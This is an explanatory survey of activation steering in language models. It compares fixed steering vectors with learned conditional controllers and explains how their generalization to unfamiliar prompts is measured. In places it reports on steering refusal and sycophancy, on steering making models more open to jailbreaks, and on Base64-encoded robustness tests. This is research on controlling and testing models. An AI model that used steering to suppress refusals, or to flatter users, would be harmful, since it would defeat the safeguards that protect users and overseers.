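# Do learned conditional controllers generalize beyond the situations they were trained on?

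## What conditional controllers are and what generalizing would mean

Activation steering techniques change the behaviour of a neural network, most often a large language model, by altering the numbers it computes while it runs and leaving its trained weights unchanged. In the simplest version, an engineer finds one direction that corresponds to a behaviour, such as refusing requests, and adds it to the network's internal state on every input. A conditional controller replaces that constant with a small trained module, which computes the change from the input, the network's current state or an instruction such as "answer more formally". Researchers train these modules on limited sets of examples and then run them on new text, so the modules' usefulness depends on whether they still compute the right change.

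### Activations and the residual stream

Most language models that researchers steer are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of the word "cat", which might become token number 1777 and then a vector beginning with 0.41. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from the other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The vector computed for one token at one layer is called an activation, and in current language models it often has more than a thousand entries.

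Layers do not overwrite one another's work. Each computes something from the activation it receives and adds the result back:

activation after the layer = activation before it + what the layer computed

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It is the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far, and whatever enters it stays there unless a later layer removes it. Steering at a single layer can work because a vector added halfway up the stack is present in the input of every layer above.

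### The fixed steering vector

The usual recipe needs two sets of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that lacks it. The engineer runs the model on both, records the activations at a chosen layer, averages each set and subtracts:

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues build the two sets from matched pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, once followed by the answer letter that fits the behaviour and once by the letter that does not. Because the question is identical, the subtraction cancels most of what is unrelated to the behaviour.

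To steer, the engineer adds the vector back while the model generates text:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation, h' is the activation after steering, and α is the steering coefficient, which sets how strongly the vector shifts the activation. A negative coefficient shifts it in the opposite direction. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, about eating only dessert at every meal. With a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the model praised the plan when the coefficient was 2 and warned about sugar, calories and fat when it was −2.

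The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores a concept as a direction in activation space, so that moving along the direction strengthens or weakens the concept. Braun judges it almost certainly false that nearly all concepts in transformers work this way, which is the strong version of the hypothesis, but considers the weak version, that some approximately do, well supported.

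A fixed vector can still affect the output in different ways. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that its effect depends on the activation it is applied to and on everything the network computes afterwards.

### Why make the change depend on the input

Inputs differ in how much of the behaviour they already produce. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, treat an activation's position along the steering direction as a measure of how strongly the behaviour is present. A fixed coefficient moves every activation the same distance along that direction, so the final position depends on the prompt. Suppose 0 is typical of a model about to comply and 1 of a model about to refuse. A push of 1 moves a harmless request from 0 to 1, but it moves a harmful request from 1 to 2, well past anything typical.

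*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) observes that a steering coefficient has no effect if it is too small and degrades the text if it is too large. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) argue that any single coefficient will therefore push some inputs too little and others too much. Even one answer may need several coefficients. One of their examples is a structured output in which one field should become more positive in tone, another should become more negative, and a third should stay an exact copy of the source text.

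Sometimes the direction has to change as well. *Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from safety. A safe model should decline a request for help with an illegal activity, but it should engage with a question about personal finances and recommend an expert. Both responses are safe, but a push towards refusal suits only the first. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point geometrically. Inputs occupy different regions of activation space, and the best route to a concept differs from region to region, so one averaged direction over-corrects some inputs and under-corrects others.

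In extreme cases, no coefficient can fix this. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes target activations in two separate clusters, with the starting activations between them. In one dimension, suppose the targets are at −5 and +5 and the starting points are at 0. The mean of the targets is also 0, so the difference of means is 0, and multiplying it by any α still gives 0. A rule that moved each activation to its nearest cluster would avoid this problem.

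All these remedies fit one general form:

h' = h + Δ(h, c)

Here Δ is the change and c is a condition, such as a written instruction or a setting. The fixed vector is the special case where Δ = αv for every h and c. Hsu and colleagues keep the direction v and compute the coefficient α from h, while Parekh and colleagues have a small network predict the whole vector. Writing Δ as a function of h simplifies slightly, because a controller may take its input from a different token or layer than the one it changes.

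Some methods that go by other names also fit this form. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes both steering and adapters, which are small sets of added weights, as changes to the activation. The change is constant for a steering vector and depends on h for an adapter. The smallest kind of adapter fits the form exactly, because it adds one fixed direction, scaled by an amount that depends on the input, as *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) notes. Evidence about adapters is therefore relevant to controllers too.

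An engineer using a fixed vector knows in advance what push an unfamiliar input will get, and is uncertain only about its effect. A controller has to predict the push, using a function that training constrained only near the training examples. Braun describes the choice as a trade between two errors. A constant push may be too simple to express the right change. A flexible function can express it, but many different flexible functions fit the same small training set, and most of them may be wrong elsewhere. Whether the added expressiveness outweighs the added room for error has to be tested, and the answer can differ depending on how the input is unfamiliar.

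### Four kinds of novelty

The mildest case is a new input for a known behaviour. The condition c appeared in training, but the text has an unfamiliar topic, language or system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation). Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, treat English prompts as familiar and test on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, add sentences to the prompt to encourage or discourage the target behaviour.

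A new instruction changes c itself. Only a controller that takes instructions as input can be tested this way; a module trained only for refusal has no input for an instruction such as "write in rhyme". *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) generates steering vectors from written instructions, including some held out of training.

A new combination has familiar parts that did not appear together in training. If training covered formal French, casual French and formal German, then casual German is a held-out combination. Finally, some inputs are designed to cause failure, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals.

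Success on one of these is little evidence of success on the others, because each depends on a different part of Δ. A controller that looks up a good stored vector for each training instruction could do very well on new inputs, but it would have no vector for an instruction missing from its table. Conversely, a controller trained only on everyday English questions might turn unseen instructions into vectors that work well for such questions but poorly for contracts or Korean text.

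When conditions are combined, the changes they trigger must work together, which tests of single conditions can't check. If two steering directions are not perpendicular, moving the activation along one also moves it along the other. The combined change may also be too large. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that activations normally stay near a region that the later layers were trained on, and that output degrades as steering moves them away from it. Two changes that each keep the activation close enough to that region may together move it too far away.

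Hostile inputs differ from other inputs because an attacker searches for ones that make the controller fail, whereas an ordinary test draws inputs from some source and averages the results. A controller that behaves well on 99 of 100 ordinary inputs has an excellent average, but an attacker can still find the inputs on which it fails. Goyal and Daumé (2026) found in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that steering which kept its intended effect on unfamiliar prompts still made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

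### Efficacy, specificity and retention

Goyal and Daumé separate two requirements for steering. Efficacy is how well steering produces the intended behaviour, and specificity is how well it leaves everything else unchanged. Their main example is overrefusal, where some safety-trained models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering has efficacy here if it gets the model to answer the prop-knife question.

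Specificity takes more checking, and they divide it by what should have stayed the same. The model should still write fluently and do arithmetic (general specificity), refuse to explain how to make a bomb (control specificity), and refuse even when the bomb request arrives inside a jailbreak (robust specificity). Robust specificity is easy to confuse with efficacy on new inputs because both involve unfamiliar prompts, but it concerns a neighbouring behaviour that steering was meant to leave unchanged, rather than the behaviour it was meant to change.

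Published scores sometimes combine the two. Yang and colleagues grade each response from 0 to 2 on three counts: whether it expresses the target concept, whether it addresses the request and whether it is fluent. They combine the grades with a harmonic mean, an average that low values dominate. A response graded 0 on any count scores 0 overall, even if it expresses the concept perfectly.

For generalization they use retention, the share of the steering gain that survives a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the inputs of training and those of use:

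retention = (gain over the unsteered model on shifted inputs) / (gain over the unsteered model on familiar inputs)

They compare gains because raw scores also depend on how well the unsteered model does in each setting; the model may, for example, be weaker in Korean. They also choose each method's steering strength once, on familiar prompts, and keep it fixed to test whether the method works in new settings without retuning.

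An invented case shows what the ratio captures. Suppose the unsteered model scores 40 on both familiar and shifted inputs.

| | Score, familiar | Score, shifted | Gain, familiar | Gain, shifted | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | 70 | 55 | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Conditional controller | 90 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The conditional controller scores 5 points higher than the fixed vector on shifted inputs, so it is the better choice for them. But it also loses more of its gain, dropping 30 points from its score on familiar inputs while the fixed vector drops 15. A score measured only on familiar inputs is therefore a less reliable guide to how the controller will perform on shifted ones. "Generalizes better" describes the controller if it means a higher score on shifted inputs, and the fixed vector if it means a smaller drop.

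The baseline on shifted inputs matters as much as the steered scores. If the unsteered model had scored 50 on those inputs, the gains would shrink to 5 and 10, and retention would be 17% for the fixed vector and 20% for the controller. The ranking would reverse even though every steered score stayed the same. Retention also becomes erratic when the gain on familiar inputs is small. A method that adds 2 points on familiar inputs and 3 on shifted ones has 150% retention, even though both gains are tiny.

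Tan and colleagues use a different measure, relative steerability. They measure how steeply the behaviour rises with the coefficient, then divide the original vector's slope in the new setting by the slope of a vector extracted in that setting. Some behaviours are hard to steer in a given setting by any method, and this difficulty lowers a method's retention. Relative steerability largely removes this effect, but it requires training data from the new setting.

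Both ratios reflect only what the score measures, and usually only its average. A mean gain of 15 points can come from gaining 15 on every input, or from gaining 30 on three quarters of them and losing 30 on the rest. Side effects can also grow while the intended behaviour stays the same. On unfamiliar prompts, Yang and colleagues often found that answers still contained the target concept but had become less fluent and less relevant to the request.

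## Choosing the form of the controller

A controller's formula limits, before any training, which changes it can make to an activation and how large they can be. The designs below range from a two-position switch to networks that produce new parameters for every instruction.

Several designs start from a score, w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a vector with one learned weight for each entry of h, and b is a learned constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results.

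### Switching a fixed push on and off

The most restricted design keeps the fixed steering vector and adds a switch. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, call it CAST, short for conditional activation steering. It needs an ordinary steering vector v, for instance for refusal, and a condition vector u that represents a type of prompt, such as harmful requests:

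h' = h + f(sim(h, proj_u h)) · αv

Here proj_u h is the part of the activation that lies along u, and sim is cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. The function f returns 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. At some layers the comparison must be reversed, so that low similarity turns the push on.

Lee and colleagues obtained both vectors without gradient descent. For the harmfulness condition, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 in each of 45 categories, and matched each with a harmless instruction. They averaged the model's activations over all the tokens of each prompt, centred the averages and took the direction along which they varied most. They then used a grid search to choose the layer, the threshold and whether the condition is met above or below that threshold.

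CAST can express rules such as "refuse if the prompt contains hate speech or adult content", which joins two switches with an "or". Reversing the comparison gives rules such as "refuse unless the prompt is about legal advice". CAST cannot express degrees, so a prompt barely over the threshold gets the same push as one far over it. It also cannot stop halfway through an answer, because it adds v at every later step once the condition holds.

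These limits make CAST's mistakes easier to anticipate. It can only leave the model unsteered or apply one fixed push, and an engineer can test both in advance. The switch can choose wrongly between them, but it can't produce a push of unfamiliar size. However, the projection of an activation onto u never points away from the activation, so h and −h receive the same similarity. An unfamiliar input can therefore trip the switch even when its activation points away from the condition.

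### Scaling the push

Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS) replaces the switch with a dial. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, blend the original activation with a steered one:

h' = (1 − g)h + g·T(h), where g = σ(w·h + b)

T can be any existing steering method. The logistic function σ turns the score into a gate g between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 5 gives about 0.993 and a score of −5 gives about 0.007. If T adds a fixed vector λv, the formula simplifies to h' = h + gλv, so the steering coefficient is always between 0 and λ. The gate has a new value for every token and layer.

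To train the gate against toxic language, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless control sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence, compressed them to the five directions of greatest variation, and fitted a logistic regression at each layer to tell the two groups apart. With only 64 points in more than a thousand dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, even if they differ only by noise. The compression leaves the classifier fewer accidental patterns to use.

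Even on familiar text, the gate works on activations somewhat unlike those it was trained on. It is trained on unsteered activations averaged over each sentence, but in use it scales the push for single tokens, whose activations lower layers have already steered. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues expect this earlier steering to do little harm, because an activation that has already moved away from the toxic region gets a lower g and therefore a weaker push. A version they trained on steered activations did about as well.

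A gate between 0 and 1 cannot push harder than λ or reverse the push. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, remove the upper limit. They started by measuring the pushes that a written instruction produces. They ran a model on the same response with and without the instruction in the prompt, and subtracted the activations token by token. In a small Llama model told to be sycophantic, the instruction shifted some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all. Their controller imitates this unevenness with the coefficient

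α · max(0, w·h + b)

which is zero for any token with a negative score and grows without limit for positive ones. They train w, b and the steering vector itself, in one version by making the steered activations match those that the instruction produced.

Contextual linear activation steering (CLAS), the method of Hsu and colleagues, removes the lower limit too. It uses the score itself as the coefficient:

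h' = h + (w·h + b)v

Hsu and colleagues combine w and b into one "sensing vector" c and write the coefficient as c·[h, 1], the dot product of c with the activation h after appending a 1. (Elsewhere in this section, c is the condition.) Setting w to zero leaves b, a fixed coefficient for that layer. Because the coefficient can be negative, the single vector it multiplies is enough for a structured output whose fields need opposite tones.

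Hsu and colleagues first extract v, usually from 200 labelled prompts, and freeze it. They then learn the sensing vectors from ten prompts paired with completions that show the behaviour. For C++ coding, each prompt is a programming problem that does not name a language, and its completion is a C++ solution. The sensing vectors start at zero, and gradient descent adjusts them at all layers to make these completions more probable. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 entries, this fits 131,104 numbers to ten completions. Each completion contains many tokens, but ten texts can cover only a few topics and styles.

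CLAS and DSAS also have different training objectives. The DSAS classifier learns to recognise unwanted text, and its loss does not depend on how steering changes the output. CLAS learns coefficients that make the desired text more likely. Hsu and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason DSAS did no better than a fixed coefficient in their own comparison. However, the CLAS objective rewards the use of any cue in the activation that helps with the ten completions, even if the cue is unrelated to the behaviour.

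A designer can also choose a controller between CLAS and a fixed vector. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya et al., 2026) adds a penalty that pulls every coefficient towards a constant that worked well on its own. Removing the penalty made the controllers substantially worse. The penalty applies only to activations from training, so it does not cap the coefficient for other activations.

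### Predicting the whole vector

All these coefficients multiply a single direction, or a steering method chosen in advance. Learning to Steer (L2S), the method of Parekh and colleagues, predicts the direction as well:

h' = h + α·N(q)

Here q is the activation of the last token of the user's query, and N is a small network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Parekh and colleagues built N for a model that accepts images and text. In their safety experiments, they take q from layer 30 and add the predicted vector at layer 15. They can use a later layer to choose the vector for an earlier one because the model processes the whole query before it generates its first token.

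Parekh and colleagues compute the training targets from pairs of prompts written for each kind of query. For a request for help with something illegal, they make one prompt by appending a text that treats the request as harmful, and another by appending a text that treats it as safe. The difference between the two prompts' activations is the target vector for that query. For questions about law, money or health, one text treats the question as one for a human expert and the other treats it as one for an AI. The network learns to predict the target from q alone by minimizing the squared error, so it needs no special prompts once trained.

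L2S can use a different direction for each query, but it adds the same vector to every token of the answer, so it would be a poor fit for an answer that needs opposite pushes in different fields. CLAS computes a new coefficient for each token but always uses the same direction, which would make it poorly suited to a set of queries that need unrelated directions.

The range of L2S is still limited. With 100 hidden units, its predicted vectors can vary in at most 100 independent directions, while a typical activation space has thousands. The training targets limit it further. The safety data covered 12 categories of query, nine with the prompts about harm and three with the prompts about experts. L2S will still produce a vector for a query outside these categories, but no training target shows what that vector should be. The squared error also compares only the predicted and target vectors,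 so training does not measure whether the steered model writes sensible text.

### Computing the change from a separate condition

The controllers so far compute the change from the network's own activations. A FiLM layer (the name stands for feature-wise linear modulation) uses a separate condition c:

h' = γ(c)⊙h + β(c)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each feature has its own scale from γ and its own shift from β. A scale of 0 switches a feature off, a negative scale reverses it, and a scale of 1 with a shift of 0 leaves it unchanged. If every scale is 1, the layer only adds a vector that depends on the condition.

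Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) introduced the layer in *FiLM* for answering questions about images. One network processes the question and outputs a scale and a shift for each feature in the main model, which processes the image. The main model has 128 features in each of four blocks, so each question produces 1,024 numbers. The researchers trained both networks together on question-and-answer pairs, whereas steering methods leave the main model frozen.

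FiLM is a special case of a hypernetwork. Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, gave that name to a network that generates the weights of another network. The idea is older: *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) traces it to work from 1992 in which a "slow" network learned to change the weights of a "fast" one. In symbols,

θ = G(c), output = F(x; θ)

where G is the hypernetwork, F is the main network, x is the input and θ is the set of parameters that G produces. Training compares the output with the correct answer and sends the error back through F into G. G thus learns to produce parameters that work, without anyone supplying examples of good parameters.

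A hypernetwork's condition can be a task description, a class label or even random noise, according to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026), and its output can be anything from a full set of weights to a small part of one. FiLM outputs scales (γ) and shifts (β). *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model* (2022) shows that when γ and β are linear functions of the condition, FiLM is exactly a linear hypernetwork that outputs only γ and β. HyperSteer, from Sun and colleagues, is also a hypernetwork, and it outputs steering vectors.

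A hypernetwork is the most flexible design here because it can in principle represent a separate controller for every condition. But each condition counts as only one example of how to turn a condition into parameters. If a dataset pairs 100 instructions with 1,000 texts each, it has 100,000 examples for learning how the steered model should respond to texts, but only 100 for learning how an instruction should turn into parameters. Adding more texts per instruction does not help with the second task.

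### Rank-one and diagonal maps

Written as matrices, CLAS and FiLM restrict the change in different ways. Multiplying out the CLAS formula gives

h' = (I + vwᵀ)h + bv

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves h as it is, and vwᵀ is a matrix built from v and w. Whatever activation it multiplies, vwᵀ returns a multiple of v, and mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one. CLAS is therefore a rank-one change to the activation plus a constant shift. For a given condition, FiLM is

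h' = diag(γ)h + β

where diag(γ) is a matrix with the scales on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

Each form can make changes that the other cannot. CLAS can add the value of feature 2 to feature 1 by setting v to the first axis and w to the second. FiLM cannot do this because, under a given condition, each new feature depends only on its own old value. FiLM can double feature 1 and erase feature 2 at the same time, which CLAS cannot do because that change does not lie along one direction.

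At 4,096 dimensions, either form needs about 8,200 numbers per layer, while an unrestricted matrix needs about 16.8 million. CLAS takes half of the 8,200 from the steering vector it has already extracted. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that AlphaSteer, a refusal method, is prone to overfitting when data is limited because its parameter count grows with the square of the dimension.

The restrictions affect generalization by determining which accidental patterns a controller can learn. A CLAS coefficient can respond to any direction in the activation, including ones unrelated to the behaviour. In a FiLM layer, one feature can't alter another in this way, although the network that computes γ and β can still learn accidental patterns in the condition. The protection also depends on the concept occupying a single feature, because scaling features one by one is a clumsy way to change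 a concept spread over many.

### Far from the training data

Take an unfamiliar activation and stretch it to t times its length. The formulas give different changes as t grows:

| Controller | Change for large t |
|---|---|
| CAST | 0 or αv |
| DSAS with a fixed vector | approaches 0 or λv |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's controller | 0, or grows in proportion to t |
| CLAS | grows in proportion to t, along v or against it |
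| FiLM with the same condition | grows in proportion to t in every feature with a scale other than 1 |

Activations are finite, so what matters in practice is how far the score w·h moves between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If it rises by 8, a CLAS coefficient also rises by 8, but a coefficient set by a logistic gate rises by at most λ, because the gate can't rise by more than 1. The gate may still saturate at the wrong end and steer a harmless sentence at full strength, but that strength can't exceed λ.

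Steering at many layers can enlarge the difference. Suppose a CLAS controller uses the same v and w at all 32 layers of a model, and the layers themselves leave the component along v unchanged. Each layer's steering then multiplies a deviation along v by 1 + w·v, because the push depends on the deviation. After 32 layers, the deviation is about 21 times its original size if w·v is 0.1, and about 3% of it if w·v is −0.1. Real controllers learn different vectors at each layer, so actual growth would be less regular. With a logistic gate and a v of length 1, the pushes total at most 32λ.

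How a controller like L2S behaves far from its training data depends on the units in its network. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained plain feedforward networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, x), on known functions and examined their predictions outside the training range. Along lines leading away from the origin, the predictions became nearly linear almost immediately, with a linear fit explaining more than 99% of their variation. The researchers also proved a version of this result for very wide two-layer networks. An L2S network with ReLU units would therefore be flexible near its training queries and close to linear beyond them, so its steering vectors could grow much as a CLAS coefficient does.

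Straight-line predictions fail when the correct function curves, so the networks did badly on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They did well on linear functions when the training data covered all directions. Errors were much larger when one input never varied in training or some inputs took only negative values.

Other units behave differently, and a network does not always follow the shape of its individual units. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network diverged on both sides, although a single GELU, a smoothed relative of the ReLU, flattens to zero on one side and grows on the other.

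Limiting a controller's range can reduce accuracy on inputs like those it was trained on. The FiLM model of Perez and colleagues learned scales from −15 to 19. When they restricted the scales to between 0 and 1, as a logistic gate does, accuracy on their image questions fell from 97.4% to 95.9%, which was no better than fixing every scale at 1. This 1.5-point drop increased the number of errors by more than half.

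### A misleading cue

A controller can fit its training data perfectly and still have learned the wrong rule. Suppose an activation has two features, h1 and h2, and the controller should bring h1 to 2 by pushing along h1 only. The correct coefficient is α = 2 − h1, but if h2 equals h1 in all the training data, the rule α = 2 − h2 fits equally well. For the activation (1, −10), the correct push is 1, but the h2 rule pushes by 2 − (−10) = 12 and moves h1 from 1 to 13.

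The table shows h1 after steering for several controllers. The training activations are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the target is always 2.

| Controller | h1 on the training data | h1 on (1, −10) | h1 on (−10, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed push of 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | −8 |
| α = 2 − h1 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| α = 2 − h2 | 2, 2, 2 | 13 | 2 |
| α = 2 − (h1 + h2)/2 | 2, 2, 2 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Logistic gate on h2, capped at 4 | 1.92, 2, 2.08 | 5 | −6 |

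In this example, the more flexible controllers are more accurate on familiar inputs but can make larger errors on unfamiliar ones. The fixed push is the least accurate on the training data, where it misses the target by up to 1. On (1, −10) it still misses by only 1, because it does not depend on h2, while the h2 rule misses by 11. The logistic gate, with coefficient 4σ(−h2), uses the same misleading cue as the h2 rule. It comes within 0.08 of the target on the training data, but because its coefficient is capped at 4, it cannot move h1 from 1 to above 5.

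Training does not favor the h1 rule. Gradient descent from zero, which CLAS training uses, would change the weights on h1 and h2 equally, because the two features are always equal in training. It would end at the averaged rule, α = 2 − (h1 + h2)/2, which reduces the error on (1, −10) from 11 to 5.5.

More data of the same kind would not reveal the problem either, because all three linear rules reach the target exactly on any held-out activation with h1 = h2. A single training example in which h1 and h2 differ would distinguish the rules. On (1, 0), the h1 rule gives 2, the averaged rule 2.5 and the h2 rule 3. Xu, Zhang and colleagues connect their requirement that training data cover all directions to the same kind of gap. If a collection of photographs shows camels only in deserts, some combinations of animal and background are missing, and a network may extrapolate incorrectly to them.

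A FiLM layer could not make this mistake under a fixed condition, because the new value of h1 cannot depend on h2. With a scale of 0 and a shift of 2, it would set h1 to 2 on every input. But it also could not follow a rule that depends on h2, such as "raise the refusal feature only if the harmfulness feature is high".

The last column of the table shows the drawback of a cap. On (−10, −10) the features agree, so the cue is not misleading, and the activation needs a push of 12. All three linear rules supply it and reach the target. The gate stops at 4 and leaves h1 at −6, and the fixed push leaves it at −8. A cap is therefore useful when a very large coefficient is more likely to come from a misleading cue than from a real need for a stronger push.

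## Measuring how a fixed steering vector fares on unfamiliar inputs

A conditional controller is worth its extra parameters only if it outperforms the fixed vector it replaces. Measuring how often and why a fixed vector fails on new prompts gives a baseline for the controller and shows which failures it would have to fix.

### Changing the instructions around a question

Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them written by a language model to test for a trait or belief, such as narcissism or an interest in science. For each dataset they extracted a mean-difference vector and added it to the activations of two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, with coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. They scored behaviour by comparing the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Steerability is the slope of this score against the coefficient,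 so a negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

The familiar setting had a neutral system prompt. For two of the four shifts, the researchers kept the vector from that setting and added a sentence to the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the trait, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans." For the other two, they extracted the vector under a system prompt that encouraged the trait and applied it to questions with a user message that discouraged it, or the reverse.

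Vectors that steered well in the familiar setting mostly steered well under the shifts too. The rank correlation between familiar and shifted steerability was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. This correlation does not measure how much steerability the vectors retained, since it would be 1 even if every vector's steerability had halved. Average steerability fell under the shifts, especially for Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat worse when the added instructions changed the unsteered model's answers more. This is a problem for steering because engineers usually want behaviour that the model does not already show.

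Even without a shift, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs in several datasets, which the averages do not show. The answer format partly explains this. Some vectors worked better when the answer that fitted the trait was labelled B, others when it was labelled A, and many when it was "Yes". These biases remained even though the training data contained equal numbers of each.

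Datasets that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769 in the familiar setting and 0.586 under the shifts. Difficulty therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour and its data than on the model.

### Warning signs in the training activations

Braun looked for the cause in the activations used to compute the vector, using 36 similar datasets and the Llama-2-7B chat model. The steering vector is the average of the differences between paired activations. This average represents the differences well if they point in similar directions, but they largely cancel out if they point in many directions. Braun found that datasets whose differences had higher cosine similarity to the vector had larger steering effects and fewer inputs on which the vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

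The lengths of the vectors show the cancellation. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would equal the reciprocal of this ratio, so about 0.5 in the first case and less than 0.25 in the second.

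Overlap between the two sets of activations is another warning sign. Braun projected the activations onto the line through the two means and computed

d' = (distance between the means) / (typical standard deviation within a set)

A high d' means that an activation's position on the line indicates whether the behaviour is present, so moving the activation along the line is likely to change the behaviour. Datasets with a higher d' were also more steerable.

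Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun extracted vectors from seven types of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet their average effects were similar. With every prompt type, steering shifted the model the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of test inputs. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple for the behaviour, however the engineer obtains it.

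Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two sets. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models. In tests on artificial activations with a known true direction, the ratio also closely tracked how well the extracted vector matched that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). A low ratio therefore suggests that the vector may point the wrong way.

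Both studies tested their vectors on other questions from the same datasets. Their measures can identify a vector that was unreliable from the start, but there is no evidence yet that they can identify one that will fail only when the inputs shift.

### Freezing the strength and changing the prompt

Because engineers cannot retune a vector for every prompt, *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets one coefficient for each method on calibration data and uses it in all later tests. It tests four kinds of fixed vector on six models and eight behaviours, again with two-option questions. One kind is the usual mean difference. Another, ITI, comes from a linear classifier trained to separate the two sets of activations. The other two use principal component analysis, which finds directions of greatest variation.

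A method has to pass three tests, which the benchmark calls gates (unrelated to the gates inside controllers):

| Test | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Control | Probability of the target answer at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model, with limits on variability |
| Utility | Average accuracy on general benchmarks falls by no more than 2 percentage points |
| Robustness | Target probability on every kind of altered prompt at least 80% of its value on ordinary prompts |

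The alterations keep the question's meaning. One adds a role prompt telling the model that an independent AI governance body is evaluating steering vectors. Others replace the option labels A and B with 1 and 2, translate the question into Chinese, or add a rule about the stance the model must take. The most drastic encodes the question in Base64, which turns text into characters that look random.

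The table shows the average probability of the target answer for refusal when four of the models are steered with the mean-difference vector. The first row is for the unsteered model.

| Prompt | Llama-2-7B chat | Llama-2-13B chat | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unsteered | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary, steered | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Role prompt | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
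| Options labelled 1 and 2 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Chinese | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Added rule | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Base64 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Role prompts and new labels did little to lower the score, and the role prompt raised it in three models. Translation lowered it by up to 0.10, though Gemma's score rose slightly. Steering Gemma on a hallucination dataset was similarly stable, with a score that started at 0.80 and stayed between 0.73 and 0.78 with the role prompt, the new labels and the added rule. Base64 lowered the scores for both behaviours to about 0.5 in every model, the score expected from random guessing between two options.

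Ding and colleagues give no unsteered scores for the altered prompts, so it is harder to tell how much of this the vector caused. The role prompt alone may have made Llama-2-13B choose refusal more often. The models may have been unable to read the Base64 questions, in which case no steering method could have produced the right answer.

The robustness ratio has the same weakness. It compares steered scores, while retention compares gains, so the ratio includes whatever the model would have done unsteered. Gemma's refusal score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 with Base64, a ratio of 0.83, and passed. Llama-2-7B's fell from 0.77 to 0.51, a ratio of 0.66, and failed. Both scores ended at chance level, and Gemma passed only because its score started lower.

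The average probability can also change little even when many answers change. When the labels changed to 1 and 2, Qwen's average target probability dropped only from 0.66 to 0.61, but the share of questions on which it chose the target answer dropped from 82% to 56%. Many of its choices must have been so close to 50% that a small change in probability reversed them.

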